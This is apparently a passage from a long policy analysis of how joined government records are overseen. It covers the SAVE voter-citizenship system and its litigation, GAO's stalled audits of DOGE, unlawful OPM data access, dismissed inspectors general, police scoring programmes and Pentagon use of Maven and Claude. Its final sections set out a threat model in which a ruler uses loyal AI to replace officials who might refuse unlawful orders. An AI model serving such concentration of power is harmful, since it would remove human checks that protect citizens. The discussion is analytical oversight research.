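By April 2026, states had together run more than 60 million voters through the new SAVE, which had flagged 21,000 of them, about one in 2,900, as potential non-citizens (Joffe-Block 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*).

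Texas, the first state to use the new system, has published the most useful follow-up data. The system flagged 2,724 people on the state's voter roll. County officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them were citizens, so at least 21% of the flags were wrong. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of the voters flagged in Travis County, which includes Austin, had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute that figure in court.

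The 21% is a minimum, because a citizen who never answers the letter remains an unresolved case. One such citizen, Anthony Nel, was born in South Africa and became an American as a teenager, when his parents naturalised. Texas removed him from the roll after he failed to reply in time. He later renewed his passport, showed it to county officials, got his registration back and voted in the state's primary this spring.

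Nel was one of four naturalised Texans who gave sworn statements in the case. Two others proved their citizenship within the 30 days Texas allowed. The fourth lost her registration without knowing it. Texas has said it will refer people to its attorney general if it deems them non-citizens and they have voted, so a citizen flagged by mistake can face a criminal investigation as well as lose their vote.

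Most of these mistakes arise because SAVE finds the right file but the file is out of date, rather than because of errors in entity resolution. People who naturalise do not have to tell SSA, and many have no reason to until they replace a card or claim a benefit. SSA warned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current". One Virginia voter tried and failed to correct the record before the November 2025 elections.

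### Why a small error rate produces many false flags

Even a very accurate check can flag more citizens than non-citizens. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered voters, 200 of whom are non-citizens. The check catches 95% of the non-citizens and wrongly flags 0.1% of the citizens. Suppose also that one in five wrongly flagged citizens doesn't answer the letter and loses their registration.

| | 0.1% of citizens wrongly flagged | 0.01% of citizens wrongly flagged |
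|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Citizens flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 66% |
| Citizens who lose their registration | About 200 | About 20 |

At the higher error rate, the state removes slightly more citizens than non-citizens, even though the system correctly classifies 99.9% of citizens. Citizens outnumber non-citizens on the roll by 5,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among citizens produces many errors.

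The real system seems to do better than this. If 21% of all 21,000 flags were wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 4,500 citizens out of 60 million voters, or roughly one in 13,000. This estimate is rough because it relies on one state's minimum figure, and other states may have better or worse data. It also leaves out citizens who got an inconclusive answer rather than a flag.

An average also doesn't show which voters get the letters. Suppose 50,000 of the million voters in the hypothetical state are naturalised, and all 1,000 people falsely flagged are among them. One in 50 naturalised voters would then have to prove their citizenship, while almost nobody born in the country would. If naturalised voters in that state leaned towards one party, most of the wrongly flagged voters would be that party's supporters, whether or not anyone intended it.

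Better records, such as automatic updates to SSA whenever someone naturalises, would reduce all these numbers. But someone would still have to decide which counties to check first, how close to an election to do it, what counts as proof and how long voters have to reply. An official with a stake in the result could make all these choices without changing the matching software. If officials ran the check only in counties that supported the other party, most of the 200 citizens removed in the example would probably be that party's voters.

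### The government's case

Federal law bars non-citizens from voting in federal elections, and states have a duty to keep accurate voter rolls. The old SAVE was poorly suited to checking them because it could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States. With the new version, states can confirm the citizenship of most voters without contacting them. Asking every voter for a passport or birth certificate instead would inconvenience far more people, including many who have neither. Texas told the Supreme Court that the new system had been "transformational".

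The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026) argues that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter" and only gives states the information in federal records. This is an important protection, since no federal official can remove someone from a state's roll by changing a code in Washington. But it protects voters only if states are somewhat sceptical of SAVE's results. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that states use SAVE because they expect to act on those results. The court also cited a televised address in July in which Trump "directed" states to remove ineligible voters "immediately".

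The government also defended the new system as a way to "break down information silos", according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. Its lawyers argued that few naturalised voters have outdated Social Security records. Sooknanan called this a "red herring", which was reasonable on the question before her, because an organisation can sue if even one member is injured. The number of such voters matters much more for entrenchment, because one lost vote, though a serious wrong to Nel, will rarely keep anyone in power.

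The small number of flags weakens the government's case too. James Percival, the DHS general counsel, accused the left of trying to stop officials from solving "problems they insist do not exist". Joffe-Block notes that research and state reviews have found voting by non-citizens to be extremely rare, and the flags are consistent with that. Even if every flag were correct, non-citizens would make up 0.035% of the voters checked, and being registered doesn't mean they voted.

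### The ruling of 22 June 2026

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the overhaul of SAVE in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the overhaul because the groups hadn't shown irreparable harm. By June 2026 Texas had cancelled some members' registrations, and she set the overhaul aside and restored the old SAVE. She found that the government had broken three laws, one of them in two ways.

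| Law | What it requires | How the overhaul broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Act | Officials must keep Social Security numbers and related records confidential if they obtained or hold them under a law passed since October 1990 | SSA gave such records to DHS, and DHS gave information from them to states |
| Privacy Act: disclosure | An agency needs the person's written consent or an exception, such as a routine use | SSA had collected the data for benefits and work authorisation, and checking voters was not a compatible purpose |
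| Privacy Act: notice | An agency must announce a new use at least 30 days ahead and invite comments | The system began on 22 May 2025, but DHS published its notice on 31 October and SSA on 12 November |
| Administrative Procedure Act | An agency must consider the important aspects of a problem and give reasons for its decision | The agencies did not consider people who had left their SSA records out of date because they could not know of the new use |

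Internal DHS reviews from July and September 2025 weaken the agencies' defence. In them, staff recorded that the new system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that weak SSA data "could cause incomplete or false results". When the agencies finally published the notices, they received tens of thousands of negative comments and changed nothing.

DHS argued that two immigration laws allowed the sharing anyway. Sooknanan answered that the first, from 1986, concerns benefits, not voting. The second, from 1996, requires DHS to answer states' questions about a person's citizenship. But the same law let SSA match Social Security numbers for a programme that checks employees, and strictly limited what SSA could reveal. Congress is unlikely to have written those limits if the general duty to answer questions overrode them.

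Sooknanan's reasoning on routine uses bears on Pell's worry that a government could make a central database lawful by publishing the right notices. DHS and SSA each published a new routine use for the SAVE data, but months late. Sooknanan objected to the delay, but she also held that checking voters was incompatible with SSA's reasons for collecting the data. If higher courts agree with the second point, publishing the notices on time would not be enough, and a government would have to ask Congress to allow the check.

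### The appeals

The government asked for a stay, an order suspending the ruling during its appeal. The Department of Homeland Security's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) said that use of the new SAVE had "quickly become widespread" and that the ruling had shaken agencies across the country. This argument gets stronger the longer an unlawful system runs, rather like ICE's argument that it depended on Palantir.

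In a separate Florida case that began in 2024, DHS signed a settlement with several states while the Washington case was under way. The settlement promised those states bulk searches by Social Security number, and on 7 July the Florida court ordered DHS to restore those functions for them, despite Sooknanan's ruling. Sooknanan had already questioned whether an agency acts in good faith when it agrees to a settlement that bars the relief another court may order. If settlements like this hold, an administration could protect a data programme from one court by deliberately losing to friendly states in another.

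On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused the stay by two votes to one. During months of argument, the government had never claimed that the new SAVE complied with the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule. It did so only after it had lost, and the majority would not excuse the delay. Judge Katsas dissented, arguing that SAVE returns information about people whom states have already identified and does not hand over their Social Security numbers (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). The majority replied that SSA plainly discloses a number when it takes four digits and gives DHS all nine, and that even confirming a number may count as disclosing it.

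Three weeks later the Supreme Court granted the stay by a 6–3 vote, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026) reports that the Court objected, in an unsigned order, that the ruling stopped the government from using "the program it believes is best suited to the task". Justice Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the burden on even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government, which she thought probably lacked the authority to act.

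The stay lets the government use the new SAVE while the appeal continues, but it did not decide whether the overhaul is lawful. The only court to rule on the merits found it unlawful. The D.C. Circuit has expedited the appeal.

### The midterms of November 2026

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The president's party lost even though his administration held the SSA and immigration files, states had run tens of millions of voters through SAVE, and he had told states to take ineligible voters off the rolls. This is good evidence that joined records had not already put American elections under his control.

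But the election was a weak test of the new SAVE. Sooknanan's ruling blocked the system from 22 June until 25 September, except perhaps in the states covered by the Florida settlement. Federal law also forbids mass changes to voter rolls in the weeks before an election, and the Supreme Court said that this "limits the potential impact" of its order in 2026. States could still look up individual voters. Any large effect would therefore have come mostly from checks that states ran before late June.

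Those checks were probably too small to change who controlled Congress. If all 4,500 wrongly flagged citizens had lost their votes, and they were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have lost about ten votes. Very few races are that close. For the same reason, a win by the president's party would not have proved that SAVE caused it.

The midterms also did not decide who holds the presidency. The president still controls DHS and SSA, and the next presidential election is in November 2028. By then the courts may have upheld the new SAVE, DHS may have finished its Citizenship Lists, and states will have had two years to check their rolls without being blocked by the pre-election ban.

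States could make the effect of those checks much easier to measure by publishing how many voters they flagged, how many proved their citizenship, how many never replied, and how many of those removed later turned up to vote. Texas has released some of these figures. If other states published the full figures by county, researchers could see whether the letters went mainly to places that vote against whoever ordered the check.

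## Whether overseers can see what is done: audits, inspectors and courts

Outsiders can check a voter purge because the names eventually disappear from a public roll, but most uses of joined records leave no such visible sign. The only proof may be in the agency's own logs, which someone with a right to see them has to request. In the United States, that job falls to Congress's auditors, the inspectors general, a few small privacy and civil-rights offices, and judges.

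An overseer may never get the records, may get them but have no power to make the agency change anything, or may win the argument only after the data has gone where it should not have. All three have happened since January 2025, and fixing one would do little about the others.

### Eighteen months of asking for records

The 20 January 2025 order that created DOGE directed agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. That March GAO, Congress's audit agency, began to examine DOGE's access at six agencies, at the request of senior Democrats in Congress. It sought to establish which systems the DOGE teams could get into and whether the agencies applied their own security rules to them.

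GAO needed the agencies to hand over evidence, including permissions, training certificates, signed rules of behaviour and background checks. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, largely describes how GAO did not get that evidence.

| Agency | What it supplied on access | What it supplied on security | Why it withheld the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Various levels of access to eight systems | Proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Litigation, and the burden on its work |
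| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access, level not given | Rules of behaviour signed by five of the six | Litigation, and the privacy of DOGE staff |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial information | Training for two members, one background check under way and one from 2017 | Denied GAO's authority, and said the law protected some information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | Nothing | Denied GAO's authority |
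| Small Business Administration (SBA) | Nothing | Nothing | Gave no reason |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | Nothing | Nothing | Gave no reason |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams could access more than 23 systems, which handled contracts, grants, staff records and finances. GAO could not establish whether team members were able to view personal information in them or alter data. This matters because someone who can read a list of grants can use it to embarrass a rival who received one, and can cut off the rival's grant if they can also edit the list.

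The missing details were often small. The SEC would not confirm that its 2017 background check had come out in the person's favour, and Education never produced the sixth signature. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) adds that Education disputed a report that a team member could see personal information in one system, but did not clarify who had administrator privileges. In February 2025 the VA's secretary said publicly that DOGE representatives were reviewing contracts there. The department then ignored GAO's requests for more than a year and, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), confirmed in June 2026 that it would neither answer nor explain why.

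None of this proves that anyone misused the data, and GAO does not allege it. An agency that had done nothing wrong might still resent an audit requested by opposition politicians. The CFPB plainly resented this one, calling it a "fishing expedition". But DOGE's defenders can't cite the audit as proof that the data was handled properly, because the agencies withheld the evidence that could have shown it.

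Two other audits, both published in April 2026, show what GAO can find out when an agency cooperates. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO found that the DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. The bureau hadn't fully applied its own controls, and one team member failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), GAO checked the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins.

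On 14 April 2025, a member of the NLRB's IT staff told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March and unlawfully got into the board's case files. GAO's review covers 16 April to 25 July, so it starts two days after the complaint and leaves out the weeks the complaint was about. The review therefore does not settle the complaint, although Bureaucracy Times, a blog on federal administration, treats its result as a clean answer. GAO said it did not want to overlap with an investigation by the board's inspector general, according to a report in the Daily Herald. That may be reasonable, but it means that finding out what happened in March depends on the inspector general's office alone.

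### Who may ask for an audit

NOAA and the SEC went further than the other agencies and denied that GAO had the right to conduct the audit. NOAA's general counsel objected that the request came from a "ranking member", the most senior member of the minority party on a committee. According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC believed that only a committee or its chair could request an audit.

The U.S. Code gives them some support. It requires GAO to evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and it doesn't mention requests from ranking members. But the same provision lets GAO evaluate a programme on its own initiative, so a ranking member's request can hardly disqualify an evaluation. A separate provision gives GAO the right to see an agency's records, regardless of who requested the audit.

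If the objection succeeded, only the president's allies could start an audit of the president's agencies when one party holds the White House and both houses of Congress, because every committee chair then belongs to the president's party. One party has held all three throughout the current Congress. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* quotes GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, telling staff that there had been "some outright denials", sometimes on this ground. The objection should matter much less in practice from January 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale, and will then be able to make the same requests as committee chairs.

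GAO can sue for records, but it has good reason to hesitate. It must first send the agency's head a written demand and wait, and the president or the White House budget director can block a suit over some kinds of document. When GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for papers from his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case, finding that GAO had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue. GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017, but a lawsuit against each agency that doesn't respond could easily last longer than the presidency it concerned.

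Auditors can only recommend changes, even when they have full access. GAO gave the Treasury's payments bureau six recommendations for protecting its data. The bureau had cooperated with the audit, and it agreed with three of the recommendations and took no position on the others. By September 2026 it had carried out none of the six, and the systems that make most of the government's payments still had the weaknesses GAO found.

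The gaps in documentation extend beyond computer access. In an August 2026 audit of DOGE's staffing, GAO asked about training in ethics and record-keeping. According to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, agencies said that 49 of roughly 60 DOGE employees had taken the ethics course but only 18 had taken the one on records. The White House, which employed most of the people GAO was reviewing, said its DOGE staff got the same ethics training as everyone else but did not supply documents to show it. Staff who don't know which messages and files they must keep may leave auditors very little to examine, even when the auditors have strong legal rights to see records.

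### The personnel files

A court did better at getting answers about DOGE's access to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM holds records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal workers, including background checks, medical files and bank details. These records would be very useful to an executive who wanted to put pressure on officials.

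In January 2025 OPM began giving DOGE access to these systems. According to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026), 20 people got administrator permissions without completing the required privacy training. Federal unions and individual workers sued on 11 February. Judge Denise Cote ruled for them on 20 October 2026, finding that OPM had broken the Privacy Act in two ways.

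The government defended the disclosure under the "need to know" exception for an agency's own employees, arguing that the DOGE agents worked for OPM and were there to modernise its technology. Judge Cote found no duty that required the data. Earlier modernisation projects had managed without personal information. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that she also found nothing in the record to support the claim that OPM had given "sweeping and expedited access" for modernisation.

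The other breach concerned security. The Act requires agencies to protect the records they hold, and OPM's own rules limited users to the permissions their work required, a principle known as least privilege. Giving 20 newcomers administrator rights was close to the opposite of this.

Cote's reading of "need to know" is the more important part for data fusion platforms, because an agency would normally rely on this exception to open a joined system to its own staff. If her reading stands, an agency will have to show how the particular records relate to the particular job, and a general aim such as modernisation will not be enough. The government put up little resistance on this point, and Cote wrote that its lawyers "barely defend its legality" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge*). They did defeat one claim, that the DOGE defendants had acted entirely beyond their legal powers, according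 to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

Their main argument was that the case was moot, meaning that nothing was left for a court to decide, because no DOGE agent still had access to the workers' personal information, OPM had new procedures, and DOGE's temporary organisation had expired on 4 July 2026. Cote still saw a risk that DOGE agents would get access again. The order that created the temporary organisation also created a permanent U.S. DOGE Service, which still exists, so in her view the expiry "narrows, but does not eliminate" the risk. She also noticed that OPM tended to make improvements in time for deadlines in the lawsuit, which suggested to her that the agency was managing the litigation rather than changing its habits.

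This is a sound rule for cases about data, because an agency can withdraw access in a minute and restore it just as fast. If withdrawing access ended the case, officials could use the files until a judge was about to rule, stop, and then resume with no ruling against them.

| Date | What happened | Time since DOGE's creation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | The president creates DOGE, and OPM starts giving it access the same month | – |
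| 11 February 2025 | Unions and workers sue | 3 weeks |
| 20 June 2025 | Cote blocks DOGE's access with a preliminary injunction | 5 months |
| 4 July 2026 | DOGE's temporary organisation expires | Over 17 months |
| 20 October 2026 | Cote rules that the access was unlawful | 21 months |

The practical effect came from the injunction, which took five months. The final ruling came more than three months after the temporary organisation had ceased to exist, when many of the agents had left the government. The court ruling against the new SAVE was somewhat quicker, coming 13 months after the system launched, but by then states had used it to check tens of millions of voters.

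Cote has still not decided on a remedy, and it is hard to think of a good one. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that after the ruling the workers still wanted her to order the deletion of any data that DOGE agents took away. OPM says it found no evidence that anyone extracted or improperly shared their data. A deletion order could not make anyone forget a colleague's medical history, and it would remove data only if OPM is wrong and people admit to copies that OPM could not find. The stray Medicaid files at ICE give little reason for confidence that they would.

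Still, unlike GAO, Cote could compel answers. *Judge orders OPM to submit DOGE access report* (Doubleday, 2025) reports that her injunction gave OPM two weeks to explain its compliance with the Privacy Act and four weeks to list what each DOGE agent could access. GAO spent 18 months trying to get much the same list from six other agencies. In April 2026 Cote also ordered OPM to name the agents involved, according to *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a statement from Democracy Defenders Fund, one of the groups representing the workers.

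But judges can't go looking for cases. The unions knew about the access because DOGE's arrival was front-page news, and they had the money and lawyers to sue within weeks. A less publicized search of the same files might never have reached a courtroom. Courts also don't all respond alike. In June 2025, the month of Cote's injunction, the Supreme Court lifted limits on DOGE's access in a similar dispute over Social Security data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

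### Two police audits that got the files

City auditors have sometimes seen far more than GAO did. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general reports to a civilian commission rather than to the police chief. In March 2019, after local campaigners pressed the commission for a review, he published his findings on the department's data-driven programmes.

One of these, Operation LASER, had begun in 2011. Officers used Palantir's software to help compile profiles of "chronic offenders", whom patrols were then meant to watch. Officers chose these people using a points system. Gang membership, being on parole or probation, a violent crime on the record, and an arrest with a handgun were each worth five points, and each recorded street stop or similar contact added one. Five stops therefore counted as much as an arrest with a handgun, and a high score gave officers a reason to stop the person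 again.

The inspector general compared the list with the records of the people on it. About 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and roughly half had no arrest for a gun crime. Police divisions chose and tracked people inconsistently. He also found that, eight years into the programme, the data were too poor to show whether it had reduced crime.

The department had suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, during the review, and the chief ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. A year later he also dropped PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would occur, citing the cost. The department kept Palantir, so the audit ended one way of scoring people but left in place the joined records that had made the scoring easy.

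Chicago's police had a more ambitious system, the Strategic Subject List, which scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either gunman or victim. A version the city released covered nearly 400,000 people. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the scores were unreliable, that the police had not properly trained officers to use them, and that controls on who could see them, inside and outside the department, were weak. The models also drew on arrests that had never led to a conviction, so an arrest could still count against a person whom a court had cleared.

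A 2016 RAND study had already given the city reason to doubt the idea. It found that the 426 people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police kept scoring people until 1 November 2019, almost three months before the inspector general published.

Neither inspector could order the police to stop, but both had the access to compare people's scores with their arrest records. They could find that the two did not match and tell a city that was already arguing about the police. The same method would work on ELITE's confidence scores or SAVE's flags if someone independent could get the underlying files. It would be less useful for finding political abuse. Both reviews examined whether the software picked out dangerous people, but an auditor checking for persecution would need to know who had searched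 for whom, and why.

### The dismissals of 2025

Federal inspectors general have some of the same advantages, since they work inside an agency and can demand its documents. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each case that a 2022 law requires before a president removes an inspector general.

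The VA, the SBA and the Department of Education, three of the agencies that would later frustrate GAO, lost their inspectors that night. They were not necessarily singled out, because the email went to inspectors across the government. But when DOGE teams arrived in the following weeks, each agency had just lost the official best placed to watch them.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025, eight months after the emails, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could send Congress the notice and remove them again 30 days later. Her logic is hard to fault, but it leaves the notice requirement with very little force, because a president who ignores it can still remove inspectors, and can do so a month sooner than if he had obeyed it.

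The inspectors' offices stayed open after the dismissals. Career auditors kept working under acting heads, and some inspectors kept their posts, including the one at the Department of Homeland Security, whose office reported in August 2026 on the failure of ICE's RAVEn platform. But an acting inspector who hopes for the permanent job has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting whoever makes the appointment. The White House can also apply pressure through funding. In October 2025 its budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several inspectors' websites went offline. It released part of the money the following month.

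Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, as a counterweight to the intelligence sharing that the commission also wanted. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democrats. One seat was already empty, so only one Republican remained, and the board could not start new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

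Two of the three sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order that summer. Their legal position was always uncertain because the statute does not say that the president needs cause to remove a member, and Walton had to infer that requirement from the board's purpose. Now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, the inference looks very weak. Even with all its members, though, the board would probably have had little to say about tax addresses or voter rolls, because its job is to review counterterrorism programmes.

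The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, inside the Department of Homeland Security, investigated complaints from the public about the department's conduct. If officers had broken down a family's door because of a wrong address in ELITE, the family could have written to the office without hiring a lawyer. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's staff, about 150 people, along with the staff of two ombudsman's offices that handled complaints about detention and immigration applications. A spokeswoman called the three offices "internal adversaries" that slowed down operations.

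Human rights groups sued that April, arguing that the department could not abolish offices that Congress had created. The department replied that it was restructuring them and would still carry out the duties the law requires. That answer is difficult to attack in court because the statute requires an officer for civil rights and civil liberties but sets no minimum staff. A department can therefore comply with only a handful of people, even as complaints accumulate. ELITE launched less than three months after the cuts.

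### The president's claim to the watchdogs

The administration has a serious constitutional argument for this, based on the theory of the unitary executive. Voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if its officials answer to the president. An inspector general has subpoenas, investigators and a budget. If no elected official can dismiss an inspector general who abuses these powers, voters can't correct the abuse. On this view, a rule that delays a dismissal by 30 days or requires reasons for it takes away part of a power the Constitution gives to the president alone.

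Democrats have made the argument too. In 1977, when Congress was drafting the law that created most inspectors general, Jimmy Carter's Justice Department objected that the inspectors' loyalty would be divided between two branches. It also thought that requiring the president to explain a removal to Congress improperly limited the removal power. Congress passed the law anyway in 1978. On his first day in office in 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general he had inherited, then rehired some after complaints.

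The reply is that inspectors general do not govern anyone, since they cannot prosecute, write regulations or stop a payment. They investigate and report to the agency's head and Congress, which needs to know how the government carries out its laws before it can decide whether to change them. A notice period also leaves the final decision on removal with the president, while giving Congress a month to ask whether the departing inspector was investigating something embarrassing.

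The president's side is probably winning the legal argument, and the *Slaughter* decision in June 2026 strengthened its position. But the stronger that position is, the less reason there is to trust joined records. If inspectors general serve at the president's pleasure, they can be very useful against a dishonest clerk or a careless contractor, but much less useful against a search that the White House wanted. Palantir's audit log has the same weakness when only the agency reads it. Cote made a related point about the Privacy Act, writing that the effectiveness of any law "ultimately depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

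The argument also applies only within the executive branch. It explains why a president might dismiss an inspector at the VA, but not why the VA may ignore GAO, Congress's own auditor. The more control the president has over the overseers inside the executive branch, the more the country depends on those outside it, and the harder it becomes to justify NOAA's refusal to deal with GAO.

On 13 May 2025, two months into GAO's audit of DOGE, DOGE emailed GAO to discuss assigning a team there, citing the executive order that had created DOGE as its authority. GAO (2025) replied three days later that it belonged to the legislative branch. A DOGE team with the access that the order promised elsewhere could have read the files of the people auditing DOGE.

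## Whether anyone can still refuse: soldiers, officials and AI companies

The people who carry out orders can stop an abuse before it happens, while auditors and judges usually learn of it only afterward. An official can refuse to hand over a file, an analyst can decline to approve a target, and a company can decline to supply the software. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need their consent, but losing this check would matter little if their refusals already achieve nothing.

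### Officials who refused in 2025

Officials began refusing within days of the inauguration. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted giving DOGE access to the government's payment systems. The department put him on leave, and he retired on 31 January 2025. GAO later found that the DOGE team got broad access to three of those systems anyway.

In February Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration (SSA), left after a dispute over DOGE's access to personal records. She had delayed DOGE by a few weeks at most. The White House replaced her with Leland Dudek, an official whom SSA was investigating for helping DOGE.

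Her acting chief of staff, Tiffany Flick, had more effect after she retired, when she described the dispute in a sworn statement for unions suing SSA. On 20 March, Judge Ellen Hollander blocked DOGE's access to personal records in that case. The Supreme Court lifted the block eleven weeks later.

Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint that August, saying DOGE staff had put a copy of the agency's master file, covering more than 300 million people, in a cloud system without the usual oversight. He resigned days later, and SSA insisted its data was secure. In January 2026 the Justice Department had to correct what it had told the court in the unions' case, acknowledging that DOGE staff at SSA had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to use voter rolls to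 overturn election results in some states. SSA had found no evidence that the group received its data, and it had learned of the agreement from an internal review, not from Borges.

Melanie Krause, the acting commissioner of the IRS, resigned in April 2025 over the agency's agreement to share addresses with immigration officials. According to ProPublica, the acting general counsel, Andrew De Mello, then refused an ICE request for 7.3 million taxpayers' addresses because he found legal defects in it. He lost the job two days later. The sharing went ahead that summer. The request that the IRS eventually processed covered 1.28 million people. If De Mello's objection caused the reduction, he kept about six million people off the list, more than any other refusal described here achieved. But ICE may have shortened the list for other reasons.

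None of these officials stopped the access for good, because the administration could find someone more willing. It didn't need AI for that, since replacing one agency head is easy. AI would matter more where an order needs thousands of people to carry it out. Properly reviewing ICE's address requests would also have taken a large staff, but the IRS processed them in bulk, so most of the employees who might have objected never saw a request.

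### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. Thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in it, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Palantir now provides the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, which is in effect a military data fusion platform.

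The Pentagon's Maven system puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark what may be a tank or a missile launcher. An analyst checks the detection and nominates it as a target, the software suggests which unit and weapon could hit it, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. The Pentagon later added language models. It used Claude in Maven to analyse intelligence until 2026, according to a BBC report republished by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

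In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the cell that chose targets during the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Rozenshtein's statement that 20 people now do what took 2,000 comes from this study, but he calls Maven a video analysis programme, while the figure is for choosing targets.

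This compares a cell in training exercises with one in a real war. It also measures only how efficiently the cell worked, not whether it chose the right targets. It leaves out everyone outside the cell, such as the people who collect the intelligence, arm the aircraft and fly them.

Those people change the earlier calculation about leaks, in which shrinking an unlawful project from 2,000 people to 20 cut the chance of exposure from 86% to 2%. If the project also needs 500 people elsewhere to carry out its decisions, whatever its size, the chance falls from 92% to about 41%. That is still a large drop, but the plotters would be taking a serious risk.

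In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Bloomberg reported that one targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The officer can still refuse a target, but has much less time to find a reason to.

The argument over speed became public after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it could tell whether a person had a real chance to stop the strike.

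AI has replaced much less of the military's office work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's own AI portal, GenAI.mil, didn't let this official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. A department with those restrictions is far from replacing its staff with loyal AI.

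### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused a demand from the US Defense Department that most of its rivals seem to have accepted. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.) The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts.

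The department had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the department asked the model to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the department to keep its word.

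In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its argument about surveillance was closer to the case against data fusion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said publicly that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The company told the department that existing law was not written with this in mind.

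The surveillance limit would have been a narrow protection against entrenchment, even if the Pentagon had kept to it. It would not have covered a search for compromising details about ten rival politicians, because that isn't mass surveillance. It would also have applied only to the Pentagon, while most of the record sharing in 2025 involved civilian agencies.

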